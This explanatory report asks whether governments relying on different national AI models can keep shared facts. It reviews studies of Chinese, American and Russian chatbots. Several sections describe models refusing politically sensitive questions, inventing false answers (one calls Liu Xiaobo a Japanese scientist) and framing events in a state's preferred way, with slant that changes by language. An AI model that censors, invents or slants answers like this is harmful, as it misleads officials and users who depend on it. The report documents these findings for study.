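# Can international AI governance build shared facts when countries rely on different AI systems?

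## Shared facts, common knowledge and national AI systems

International AI governance is the loose collection of summits, treaties, expert panels and testing agreements through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence (AI) together. Governments strike bargains more easily when they accept the same facts, as in talks over fisheries or air pollution. They used to get those facts mainly from scientists, statistical offices and diplomats, but officials now also put questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) reports that models already summarise briefings, draft assessments and compare policy designs, and that a model's verdict on the same policy can change depending on which state backs it. Meanwhile, many governments have begun to build or favour their own models.

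Suppose Greece and Turkey open talks about the Aegean Sea, where they have long disputed islands. Each delegation uses an AI assistant that runs on a model its government favours, and types in its own language. Both ask which country has the better claim to a group of islets, and how much of the pollution in the surrounding water comes from the other side's rivers. They get different answers, and neither sees the other's. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested nine models on 24 political issues, gives a reason to take this scenario seriously. It points out that Turkish-language documents may more often support the Turkish position on the Aegean islands, and Greek-language documents the Greek one, so a model that learns from both learns two accounts.

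Could differences of this kind deprive governments of the common ground that cooperation needs? That depends on what the common ground consists of.

### The shared factual baseline

A shared factual baseline is the set of findings that all parties to a negotiation treat as given, whatever they want done about them. In the pollution question, the raw data are measurements, such as the nitrogen content of water samples from forty stations. A finding is a statement that experts draw from the data by a method both sides accept, for example that rivers on the eastern shore bring in 60 percent of the nitrogen, give or take ten points. Interpretation covers what the finding means, including whether the damage is serious and who ought to pay for it. The baseline consists of the findings, so two delegations can share one while disagreeing about the interpretation.

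In practice these categories overlap. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, described the information that governments want under uncertainty as a product of human interpretation, rather than guesses or "raw" data. The 60 percent figure fits his description, since somebody had to choose the years, the stations and the model of the currents. People make these judgements well before anyone argues about payment, and a finding joins the baseline when both parties accept the judgements behind it. The baseline doesn't have to be true, since negotiators who share an error can still reach an agreement, though it may be a bad one.

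The islets are a harder case. What an old treaty lists is a factual finding, but what the list implies for ownership today is a legal interpretation. An assistant asked for "the better claim" will present both in one paragraph without marking where the finding ends.

### Common knowledge and a game for two countries

Even if both delegations reach the same finding, they may still fail to act on it, because each must also judge what the other accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose teacher will be late. Every student knows this, which makes it mutual knowledge, but each may think that nobody else does. When one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The students learn nothing new about the teacher from the announcement,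 only about what their classmates know.

A small game shows why this matters to states. Two countries share a polluted sea, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cut its pollution. Cutting is costly, and the fish recover only if both countries do it.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A does not cut** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

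Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cutting. A expects 3*p* if it cuts and gets 2 for certain if it doesn't, so cutting is worthwhile only if *p* is at least 2/3. Both countries do best when both cut, but if neither is cutting, neither gains by cutting alone.

The 3 in the table assumes that the pollution finding is correct, so a government that rejects the finding will see no reason to cut. But two governments that have both accepted it may still not cut if each has done so privately. If A thinks there is a one-half chance that B has accepted the finding, A can expect at most 1.5 from cutting, so it keeps its 2 by not cutting. If B reasons the same way, neither cuts, even though both know the facts and would be better off if both did.

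Raising A's confidence that B has accepted the finding to 90 percent does not necessarily help. If A also believes that B sees only a 50 percent chance that A has accepted it, A will expect B not to act, and so will not act itself. A public act, such as both governments endorsing the finding in front of each other, removes each side's doubt about what the other believes.

Even with common knowledge of the facts, "neither cuts" remains a stable outcome, so the countries still need some reason to expect the better one. Governments also never achieve the endless chain in full, but game theorists have worked out weaker versions. In one, published by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet in 1989, each party holds the relevant belief with at least a certain probability at every level. In this game, a probability of two-thirds at every level would be enough.

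Even if the Aegean delegations' national AI systems happened to agree, they would not supply a baseline, because two identical answers on two private screens produce mutual knowledge at best, not common knowledge. Systems that disagree can do harm even when both governments have the facts right. If A merely suspects that B's ministry relies on an assistant with a different account, A's estimate of *p* falls, possibly below two thirds.

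### Expert networks and the three tests of an assessment

Governments rarely establish technical facts themselves. They take them from experts, and it helps if the experts on both sides know one another. Haas named such a network an epistemic community: professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members may come from different disciplines and countries, but they share four things:

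1. values that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would work;
3. tests of validity, meaning agreed criteria for weighing and accepting evidence;
4. a common policy project, to which they apply their skills.

The experts gain influence when officials do not understand a problem and ask them for advice. Their interpretation becomes the routine one as members of the network take up posts in ministries and international secretariats. Haas's own example was the protection of the ozone layer. In the same issue, Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traced the shared international understanding of nuclear arms control to an American community of this type, whose theories shaped what leaders expected of a nuclear war that nobody had experienced.

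It is less certain how widely the idea applies. Haas accepted that the distribution of power between states strongly limits what experts can achieve. A study in his collection, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas away from the political fight. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that research had mostly covered groups of scientists and single cases.

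National AI systems seem most likely to disturb the third of the four features. Experts who disagree about nitrogen can settle the matter if they agree on a test. Officials who check a claim by asking their own AI assistant share no such test with the officials they are negotiating with, who ask a different one.

Whether governments use an expert finding also depends on how they see the process that produced it. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) concluded that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they strengthen the salience, credibility and legitimacy of the information together. An assessment is salient if it bears on a decision somebody has to make, credible if it is scientifically sound, and legitimate if those it addresses see it as fair. Strengthening one quality can weaken another. For example, a panel that lets governments edit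 its text may gain legitimacy with them but lose credibility among scientists. The qualities also depend on the audience. The Turkish government could give little weight to a salient and sound pollution estimate from a Greek model because no Turkish scientist helped produce it.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model's answers depend particularly on the text it learned from, the adjustments its developer made afterwards, and the language of the question.

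In pre-training, the first stage, a developer has the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and adjusts its parameters (internal numbers) until the predictions improve. Politics partly shapes what that text contains. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched an open collection of training text and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state, a rate about 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. To test whether such text affects a model's answers, they gave an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) extra training on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Across 37 countries,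 they also found that where the press is less free, models' answers in the country's main language are more favourable to its government, though this is a correlation.

In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions, adopts a certain manner and declines some requests. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open-weight models before and after this stage. They gave each model short stories about a clash between two countries, such as a military aircraft shot down after crossing a border, and had it choose which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven moved in the direction one would expect from their developer's home country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds on China to about 18 to 1 in its favour.

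That experiment used only seven models, all far smaller than leading systems. Their six-to-one split could easily be chance, and Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. The result also seems to conflict with the finding on state media, since most models were close to neutral before post-training. But the two findings may be compatible, because a forced choice between two countries measures something different from the tone of a written answer about Chinese leaders. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the models may have had leanings before post-training that their test did not bring out. The safest reading is that pre-training and post-training both matter, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in the largest models.

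A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had three American models rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from –100 (full agreement with the Ukrainian side) to +100 (full agreement with the Russian side), the average was –70.5 in Ukrainian and –45.0 in Russian. The average favoured Ukraine in every language, and the statements mostly concern blame and justification, which are matters of interpretation. Even so, two delegations that agreed to use one system but typed in their own languages could get answers that differ noticeably in how strongly they favour one side.

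A model's country of origin is therefore an unreliable guide to its answers. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), which used United Nations votes to compare models with governments, warns against inferring a model's alignment from its developer's home country.

### Why states want their own systems

Sovereign AI is a policy of keeping AI models, data and computing under national control. Its most visible product is often a national AI system, a general-purpose model that a country builds, trains or regulates to fit its own language, law or policy. In a 2026 overview, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the American share of the world's AI computing at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, which leaves other countries dependent on foreign computing. It grouped governments' motives for pursuing sovereign AI into national interest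 (including security and economic strength), technological sovereignty (control of sensitive data and critical infrastructure) and soft power.

Language is itself a reason for countries to build national AI systems. Singapore paid for SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages that the large American systems served poorly. Another worry is that models will get national facts wrong. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) recounts that Taiwan's national academy released a trial model for traditional Chinese text in 2023. When someone asked it the date of National Day, it answered October 1, the date in the People's Republic, instead of October 10, the date in Taiwan. The developers attributed the mistake partly to the model's tendency to make things up. Training data from China probably made it worse.

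The risk of being cut off from foreign AI systems was mostly hypothetical until June 2026. The American company Anthropic released two powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Days later, the German broadcaster DW reported, the US government directed Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and the company cut off access for every customer to be sure of complying. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that the public regained access to Fable 5 after 18 days. By then the G7 leaders had held their summit, and Euronews reported in *Western fears over Trump's AI 'kill switch' become reality at G7* (2026) that America's allies were unsettled and Europe's campaign for technological independence had grown stronger.

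Few governments expect to do without foreign technology. India develops models for its own languages but relies on American chips and cloud services, and Taiwan's government built its TAIDE model by further training Meta's open-weight Llama. Countries that start from the same foreign model inherit much of the same pre-training, which helps them keep a shared factual baseline. But if post-training affects a model's answers as much as Bladon and Bent suggest, a government could change those answers even on a modest budget.

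### Facts about the world and facts about AI

The Aegean delegations were asking about facts in the world, such as a border or a pollution figure. These facts exist whether or not anyone consults a model, and surveyors, laboratories and courts have long experience in establishing them. The danger in this case is that AI systems will weaken a baseline of shared facts that these institutions can already build.

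Facts about AI itself, such as what a model can do or what went wrong in an incident, are different because the system usually belongs to a company, which can alter or withdraw it, and outsiders can examine it only if they have access. In the June episode, the US government believed, as Anthropic understood it, that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said its own tests had found only a small number of bugs, all already known. Foreign laboratories could not check either account through ordinary access because the order had removed it.

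Most governments also do not treat these facts with the same urgency. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo that draws on a workshop held that same month with the Carnegie Endowment, found that debates about sovereign AI in middle powers and emerging economies centre on dependence and access, while cyberattacks, biological threats and AI agents out of control seem remote by comparison. The international reaction to the Fable order was likewise far more about the American "kill switch" than about what the model might have been able to do. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, an assessment of those dangers can be credible and still lack salience in many of the capitals that would have to act on it.

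This section reviews evidence on both kinds of fact, starting with measured differences between national models, then earlier international efforts to agree on facts, some of which failed, and finally the bodies now trying to do the same for AI.

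## What Chinese and American models say about the same questions

The Aegean delegations are invented, but researchers have put identical questions to real national systems, most often Chinese and American ones. Companies in these two countries build the strongest models, and developers elsewhere build on them, so differences between the two countries' models would affect many other governments. Their answers differ widely on Chinese politics and inconsistently on disputed islands, while differences are hard to detect in several other areas.

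### Refusals and wrong answers about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (three OpenAI GPT models and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). They drew 145 questions from three sources: events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, events that Human Rights Watch had covered in its China reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before blocking the whole site in 2015. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, though fewer with Ernie Bot.

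When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between zero and 2.8 percent.

Pan and Xu also counted wholly wrong answers, meaning those that lacked the key parts of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that she had been under arrest. DeepSeek gave wholly wrong answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. The lowest rate among the Chinese models, about 8 percent, was within the American range, so the two groups overlap on this measure but not on refusals.

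Some of the wrong answers disputed the question. One Chinese model replied that there was no official information showing Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist. Others left out the essential point, as when a model described China's internet policy without mentioning the Great Firewall. The worst answers were invented, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu accept that a model may simply be guessing where it has little training data, though censorship also reduces the data available.

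Chinese developers differ from American ones in other ways, since they train on different text, serve different customers and often have less computing power. Pan and Xu checked these explanations by also asking the questions in English. Models refused more in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between the two groups. The gap between the groups was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, about topics that a censored Chinese search engine covers openly, which one would not expect if Chinese models were weaker or more cautious about everything. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and compares existing models, so it cannot prove that government rules cause the refusals.

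Three of those four Chinese models date from 2023. In a more recent test of ten models, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that the overall gap in political refusals between Chinese and American developers depends on which models are included. They got better evidence by giving each model the same request and changing only whether the political activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional setting. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the place was China, a difference that general caution would not produce.

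The same models also refused more often to help mobilise people than to help someone express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. China's social media censors have similarly often left criticism up and removed posts that could lead people to act together. But Liu and colleagues mostly tested requests for assistance, so their result is better evidence about why Chinese models refuse than about which facts a diplomat would fail to get.

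### What the two governments require

China directly regulates the answers AI models give. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. According to Pan and Xu, a company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed this registration. The regulator also audits models' answers to politically sensitive questions, and reported that companies had strengthened their filters during a campaign in mid-2025.

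A developer risks a penalty for letting a forbidden answer through but loses little by refusing needlessly. Liu and colleagues therefore expected models to refuse more than the state itself would suppress, and their results were consistent with this. Chinese models refused some requests for plain criticism that didn't call on anyone to organise, although they could distinguish criticism from organising. The Measures themselves may also matter. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least in Pan and Xu's test, was a version from before the Measures took effect. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, and one early model isn't enough to settle the question.

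The American rule is much narrower and works through federal contracts. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma that developers must not build in. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

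The US government sets conditions on the models it buys, while the Chinese government decides which models can be sold at all. An American company can still offer the public a model that the order would bar from a federal contract. But it may not want to maintain two versions, and each administration can interpret "neutral" in its own way. None of the studies discussed here tested whether the order has changed any model's answers. The US government's testing institute has, however, scored Chinese models on how often they repeat Beijing's positions.

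A government's speech rules can also affect models that it does not regulate. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models, nearly all of them American, to write political criticism. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate …* that the models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14 percent of requests about five freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, so American developers can evidently choose whether their models refuse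 such criticism.

### Fewer refusals, more official wording

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) examines a shift that is harder for users to notice than refusal, which at least shows them that something is missing. The researchers tested nine open-weight models that read images as well as text, seven of them Chinese, one American and one French. They mainly used 200 images, most of them sensitive in China, with questions in Chinese and English. Two AI models judged each of the 21,708 answers for refusal and, separately, for "state-aligned framing", meaning that the answer advanced the Chinese government's account. An answer could count as framing if it described tanks in Beijing in 1989 as a military parade, or a detention facility in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre.

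Four of the Chinese models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Released | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

In earlier work, Pan and Xu identified refusals mainly by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". When Yang and colleagues tried a similar search on their own data, it caught 73 percent of the refusals but under 5 percent of the state-aligned framing. Someone who tracked only refusals would conclude that Qwen had become more open.

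Four generations are too few to establish a trend. These four also differ in size, and the last differs in design. All nine models are small. Framing is a matter of judgement, and three human experts who checked 200 answers agreed far less about it than about refusals. The AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts marked, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table.

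The evidence for a difference between countries is weaker than the evidence for a difference between model generations. State-aligned framing appeared in 12.9 percent of the Chinese models' answers and 4.0 percent of the others', but with only two models in the second group, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap was about 12 percentage points on sensitive images and about 3 on harmless ones, which fits Pan and Xu's finding on less sensitive questions. Officials will type a name more often than they upload a photograph, and naming subjects in text without an image raised state-aligned framing to 36.5 percent across the nine models, from 9.8 percent when the same subjects appeared as images.

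### One model, two languages

All nine models, including the American one and the French one, used state-aligned framing more often when the question was in Chinese. The maker's country is therefore only one cause of slanted answers, and Waight and colleagues explain how the language of the question could also slant them.

The first of the six studies searched open training text and found 3.1 million matches with state-coordinated media, or 1.64 percent of all the Chinese documents. The share was up to 24 percent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer could not remove this material by blocking official websites, because other sites have copied it.

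That search covered an open collection, and companies don't publish what they train on. So in the second study, the researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave commercial models the first ten words and checked whether they produced the other ten. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included those phrases.

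In the third study, researchers gave Llama 2 extra training on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news about the same events, or ordinary web text. All three made the model's answers more favourable to China's government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democratic country. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and to Chinese in its traditional script, which share characters with the training text.

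In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English. They saw both answers in one language, without labels. They picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, but about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. An AI judge made the same comparison for other American models. The gap was wider for larger models, at 88.2 percent for Claude Opus and 68.8 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The fifth study repeated the exercise with questions that real users had typed and found the same result.

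The sixth, the audit of 37 countries, included only countries home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language, so that the local press would probably dominate the text in that language. For countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable to the government as answers in English, or slightly less so.

One possible objection is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China regardless of state influence. The third study partly answers this, since ordinary Chinese web text, used as a control, had a weaker effect than scripted news. A full test would require training a commercial model twice, once without any text shaped by state control, which nobody outside the companies can do. Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

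The models in the original paper are now old, so the team reran parts of it. *Model Audit*, a page on their companion site, covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 828 political prompts, all nine described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the team, reports that a country's press freedom still correlates strongly (–0.89) with the slant of answers in its language.

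DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between the two languages, but only because its English answers were already strongly pro-Chinese. A test of the language gap alone would have made it look like one of the more balanced systems. The team therefore compared models with each other in the same language and estimated the odds that a model's answer would be judged more favourable to China than the average answer. *Cross-Model Audit* explains this method. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds were about 40 to 1 in both languages, so a judge would pick its answer over the average one in roughly 40 of every 41 comparisons.

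Refusal rates no longer clearly distinguish Chinese models from American ones. On the same 828 prompts, which covered six countries, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent. But in the rerun of the 37-country audit, *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek refused 33.6 percent and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent. The rerun left refused prompts out of its favourability scores, which the original paper had not done, and used AI judges throughout.

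### Islands, borders and old wars

Chinese and American models' results overlapped even on Taiwan, the subject on which one would most expect them to differ. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages, while Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either. Grok 3, an American model, passed five in Chinese and six in English, the same scores as the Chinese model MiniMax M2. The French model Mistral Large 3 did worse than both.

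Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, did most of the scoring. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty or self-government, so the test measures agreement with one party to the dispute. A model could name Taiwan's president correctly and still fail if it also called the island a province of China. But some failures concerned plain facts. When Ko asked Qwen3 Max for the date of Taiwan's National Day, the service returned an error.

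Ko puts most emphasis on a different result, that DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. He suspects that its developer tuned the English answers to spread Beijing's position abroad, but admits that this is speculative. Another possible explanation is that his Chinese questions used the traditional script, the standard in Taiwan, which may have led the model to draw on Taiwanese text. The statistical evidence is also weak. The model passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none showed the reverse. Ko calculates a 4.6 percent probability of such a result by chance, but the exact version of his test, which suits small counts better, gives 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5 percent.

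Other territorial disputes produce weaker patterns. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested five older models on four East Asian disputes, in four languages and four question formats. A Korean model supported Korea's claim to the Dokdo islets, which Japan calls Takeshima, in 12 of 16 answers. China's Qwen1.5 supported its own country's claim far less often in the dispute over the islands that Japan calls Senkaku and China calls Diaoyu. Seven of its answers favoured China, six favoured Japan and three were unusable. None of its English answers favoured China. The Japanese model did not favour Japan in that dispute either. Sixteen answers per dispute is a small sample, but it would have been enough to reveal a fixed national line.

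In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), who work at Russian institutes, tested four models on 109 historical events. For each event, they gave the models a neutral description and two national viewpoints, and asked which viewpoint was correct. On events between the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81 percent of the time. China's Qwen2.5 most often judged the two views equally correct, but it also chose the American view more often than the Chinese one, 31 percent to 21. Russia's GigaChat mostly chose the American view too. The percentages come from 14 events asked three times each, so Qwen's preference amounts to 13 answers against 9.

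When Salnikov and colleagues added an instruction to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models chose the Chinese view at least 92 percent of the time. This one-line instruction affected the answers far more than the developer's country did, which matters for a ministry that sets up its own assistant.

### Where the models agree

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models share the values of their home countries. The researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that thousands of Chinese and American people had already filled in. One covers moral priorities, such as loyalty and equality. The other, part of the World Values Survey, covers how justifiable respondents find actions such as divorce or euthanasia. The researchers measured how closely each model's pattern of ratings matched each person's, on a scale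 where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, their average match with American respondents was 0.30 higher than with Chinese respondents, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese developers. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was a Chinese citizen, narrowed the gap slightly. The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence because it hardly distinguishes the two publics. The average Chinese respondent's answers on it matched individual Americans a little better than individual Chinese people.

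This is compatible with Pan and Xu's results. Chinese regulators check a model's answers about the Party and national unity, and have much less reason to care how it rates divorce. Where nobody intervenes, Chinese and American models are probably similar because their developers train them on much of the same web text.

Chinese and American models also appear to share scientific and technical knowledge. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model includes results on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 school and university subjects. DeepSeek-V3 got 88.5 percent right and GPT-4o 87.2 percent. Each question has one correct option, so the two models must have given the same answer to at least 75.7 percent of them (88.5 + 87.2 – 100). Both scores may overstate the models' knowledge if some of the questions were in their training data. On Chinese politics,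 however, GPT-4o refused none of the questions in Pan and Xu's test, while a DeepSeek model refused more than a third.

Chinese and American models probably agree on climate science, but this is an inference, because none of these researchers put climate questions to both groups. The Chinese government accepts that human activity is warming the planet, so its official position gives Chinese developers no reason to have their models dispute it. The political pressure in 2025 came from the American side. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on the same day as the order on "woke AI", recommended removing references to climate change from the government's framework for managing AI risk. That recommendation does not tell developers to make their models deny warming, and the order calls for scientific accuracy.

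### Which kinds of fact diverge

Chinese and American models' answers differ most on facts that one state suppresses. Some Chinese models refuse to answer, leave out facts or make them up on questions with documented answers, such as who Liu Xiaobo was or what happened in Beijing in 1989. In a negotiation, this does more damage than an open disagreement, because an official whose AI assistant leaves out an event has no reason to raise it with the other side.

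On other facts, the models have the same information but mention different parts of it depending on the language of the question. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including five Chinese and five American ones, in twelve languages on who invented things such as radio and printing. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers named one inventor and left out the rivals. But Alexander Popov, Russia's candidate for the inventor of radio, appeared in 85 percent of the answers in Russian and only about half of those in other languages. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, appeared 19 percentage points more often in Chinese. The most famous names, such as Marconi and Bell, appeared almost every time in any language. Two delegations asking the same question in different languages could therefore both get fair answers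 that mention different inventors.

Chinese and American models also give different answers to questions of blame and ownership, as expected, since governments disagree about them. The language and the instructions can affect these answers as much as the developer's country does.

Chinese and American models appear to differ least on measurements and textbook science, which is encouraging for the Aegean delegations' nitrogen figure. This holds only while the subject isn't political, and users can't always tell when it has become so. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

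## Russian chatbots and state-run fact-checking

A slanted chatbot answer does limited damage if only one official sees it, but more if a government treats it as verified and other institutions repeat it. Russia is a good place to look for this because its government backs a fact-checking network and has had a law on national AI models since September 2026. Gregory Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, argues that state fact-checking and national AI are growing together and that this will undermine shared facts.

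### From fact-checking to official facts

Independent fact-checkers publish verdicts on public claims together with their evidence. According to Asmolov, governments copied this format as the fact-checkers became prominent. In the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, each side has its own checkers, whose verdicts mostly give supporters reasons to dismiss the other side. In Russia, the state-backed project War on Fakes endorses claims that fit the official account and labels opposing ones manipulation.

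Experts were the first fact-checkers, and websites later enlisted volunteers. The Russian state then did the same during the COVID-19 pandemic, when its Coronafake project had users collect news reports that contradicted official accounts of matters such as the number of casualties. Language models now do some of the checking work, such as spotting claims worth checking. Whoever controls a model gains power over what counts as false, because a model usually gives one verdict without showing how it got there, while volunteers disagree in public.

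States want that control. BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, adopted declarations in Russia in 2024 and in Brazil in 2025. Asmolov reads them as calls for sovereign national models to counter Western dominance. The declarations don't oblige anyone to build a model, but Russia is also trying to sell AI abroad. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026), the state-controlled bank Sberbank, which makes the chatbot GigaChat, is courting countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that cannot afford to develop their own AI. A buyer could have the system use its own government's terminology on political and historical questions. Russia might then spread the practice of building official answers into chatbots, even if those answers differ from its own.

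In the last step, rival national systems certify conflicting claims as true, and the shared base of facts erodes. Asmolov expects this of democracies too, since they may also build models that carry their own assumptions. He worries mainly that citizens would lose a resource for democratic debate. He does not ask whether this would affect negotiators in the same way.

Asmolov calls the existing evidence "partial". He quotes Andrey Kondrashov, head of the Russian state news agency TASS, who told a media forum in Beijing that Russia's fact-checking network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent because it doesn't show that such a system is working.

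### The Global Fact-Checking Network

Kondrashov was talking about the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN). Its organisers announced it at a forum on November 20, 2024, according to the European Digital Media Observatory's article *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking*. TASS founded it with ANO Dialog, a non-profit that Moscow's city government set up. DW notes that an alliance of European news agencies had suspended TASS in 2022, and that the European Union had sanctioned ANO Dialog in 2023 for spreading disinformation and running War on Fakes.

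The network's name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, the established association of independent checkers, and Euronews (2025) thought this was probably deliberate. Its procedures also look familiar. Applicants must sign a code, complete training and pass a compliance check, according to the Russian Embassy in Nepal's *On the Code of Responsible Fact-Checking*. TASS's *Global Fact-Checking Network publishes over 100 free training resources* reports that the network has more than 95 experts from 47 countries. The network has the outward signs of what Cash and colleagues call credibility and legitimacy, but two organisations close to one government founded it.

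When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that ChatGPT advances Russia's interests, a GFCN contributor declared in a fact-check that NRK had lied. Maiquel Rosauro, who analysed the network's output for the fact-checking organisation Lupa, found that the check rested on praise for TASS. It left out the investigation behind NRK's report, in which the ratings company NewsGuard found that a Moscow-based network was seeding Western AI tools with Russian propaganda. A national language model could produce such verdicts faster and in more languages, though the GFCN contributor did not need one to write this.

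### What Russian chatbots refuse to discuss

If Russian models are to certify official facts, they have to state them. In early 2025 they mostly refused to. Journalists at Holod, an independent Russian outlet, put political questions to China's DeepSeek and to YandexGPT, from the Russian technology company Yandex. Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* (2025) added GigaChat and published a selection of the answers, all to questions in Russian:

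| Topic | DeepSeek | GigaChat | YandexGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen Square, 1989 | Described the protests and the killings | Refused, then explained the "Tank Man" photograph, then refused to give a death toll | Not reported |
| Status of Taiwan | Part of the People's Republic | Disputed, with both positions | Not reported |
| Invasion of Ukraine | Gave a chronology and both sides' accounts | Refused to say what happened on February 24, 2022 | Pointed to a web search |
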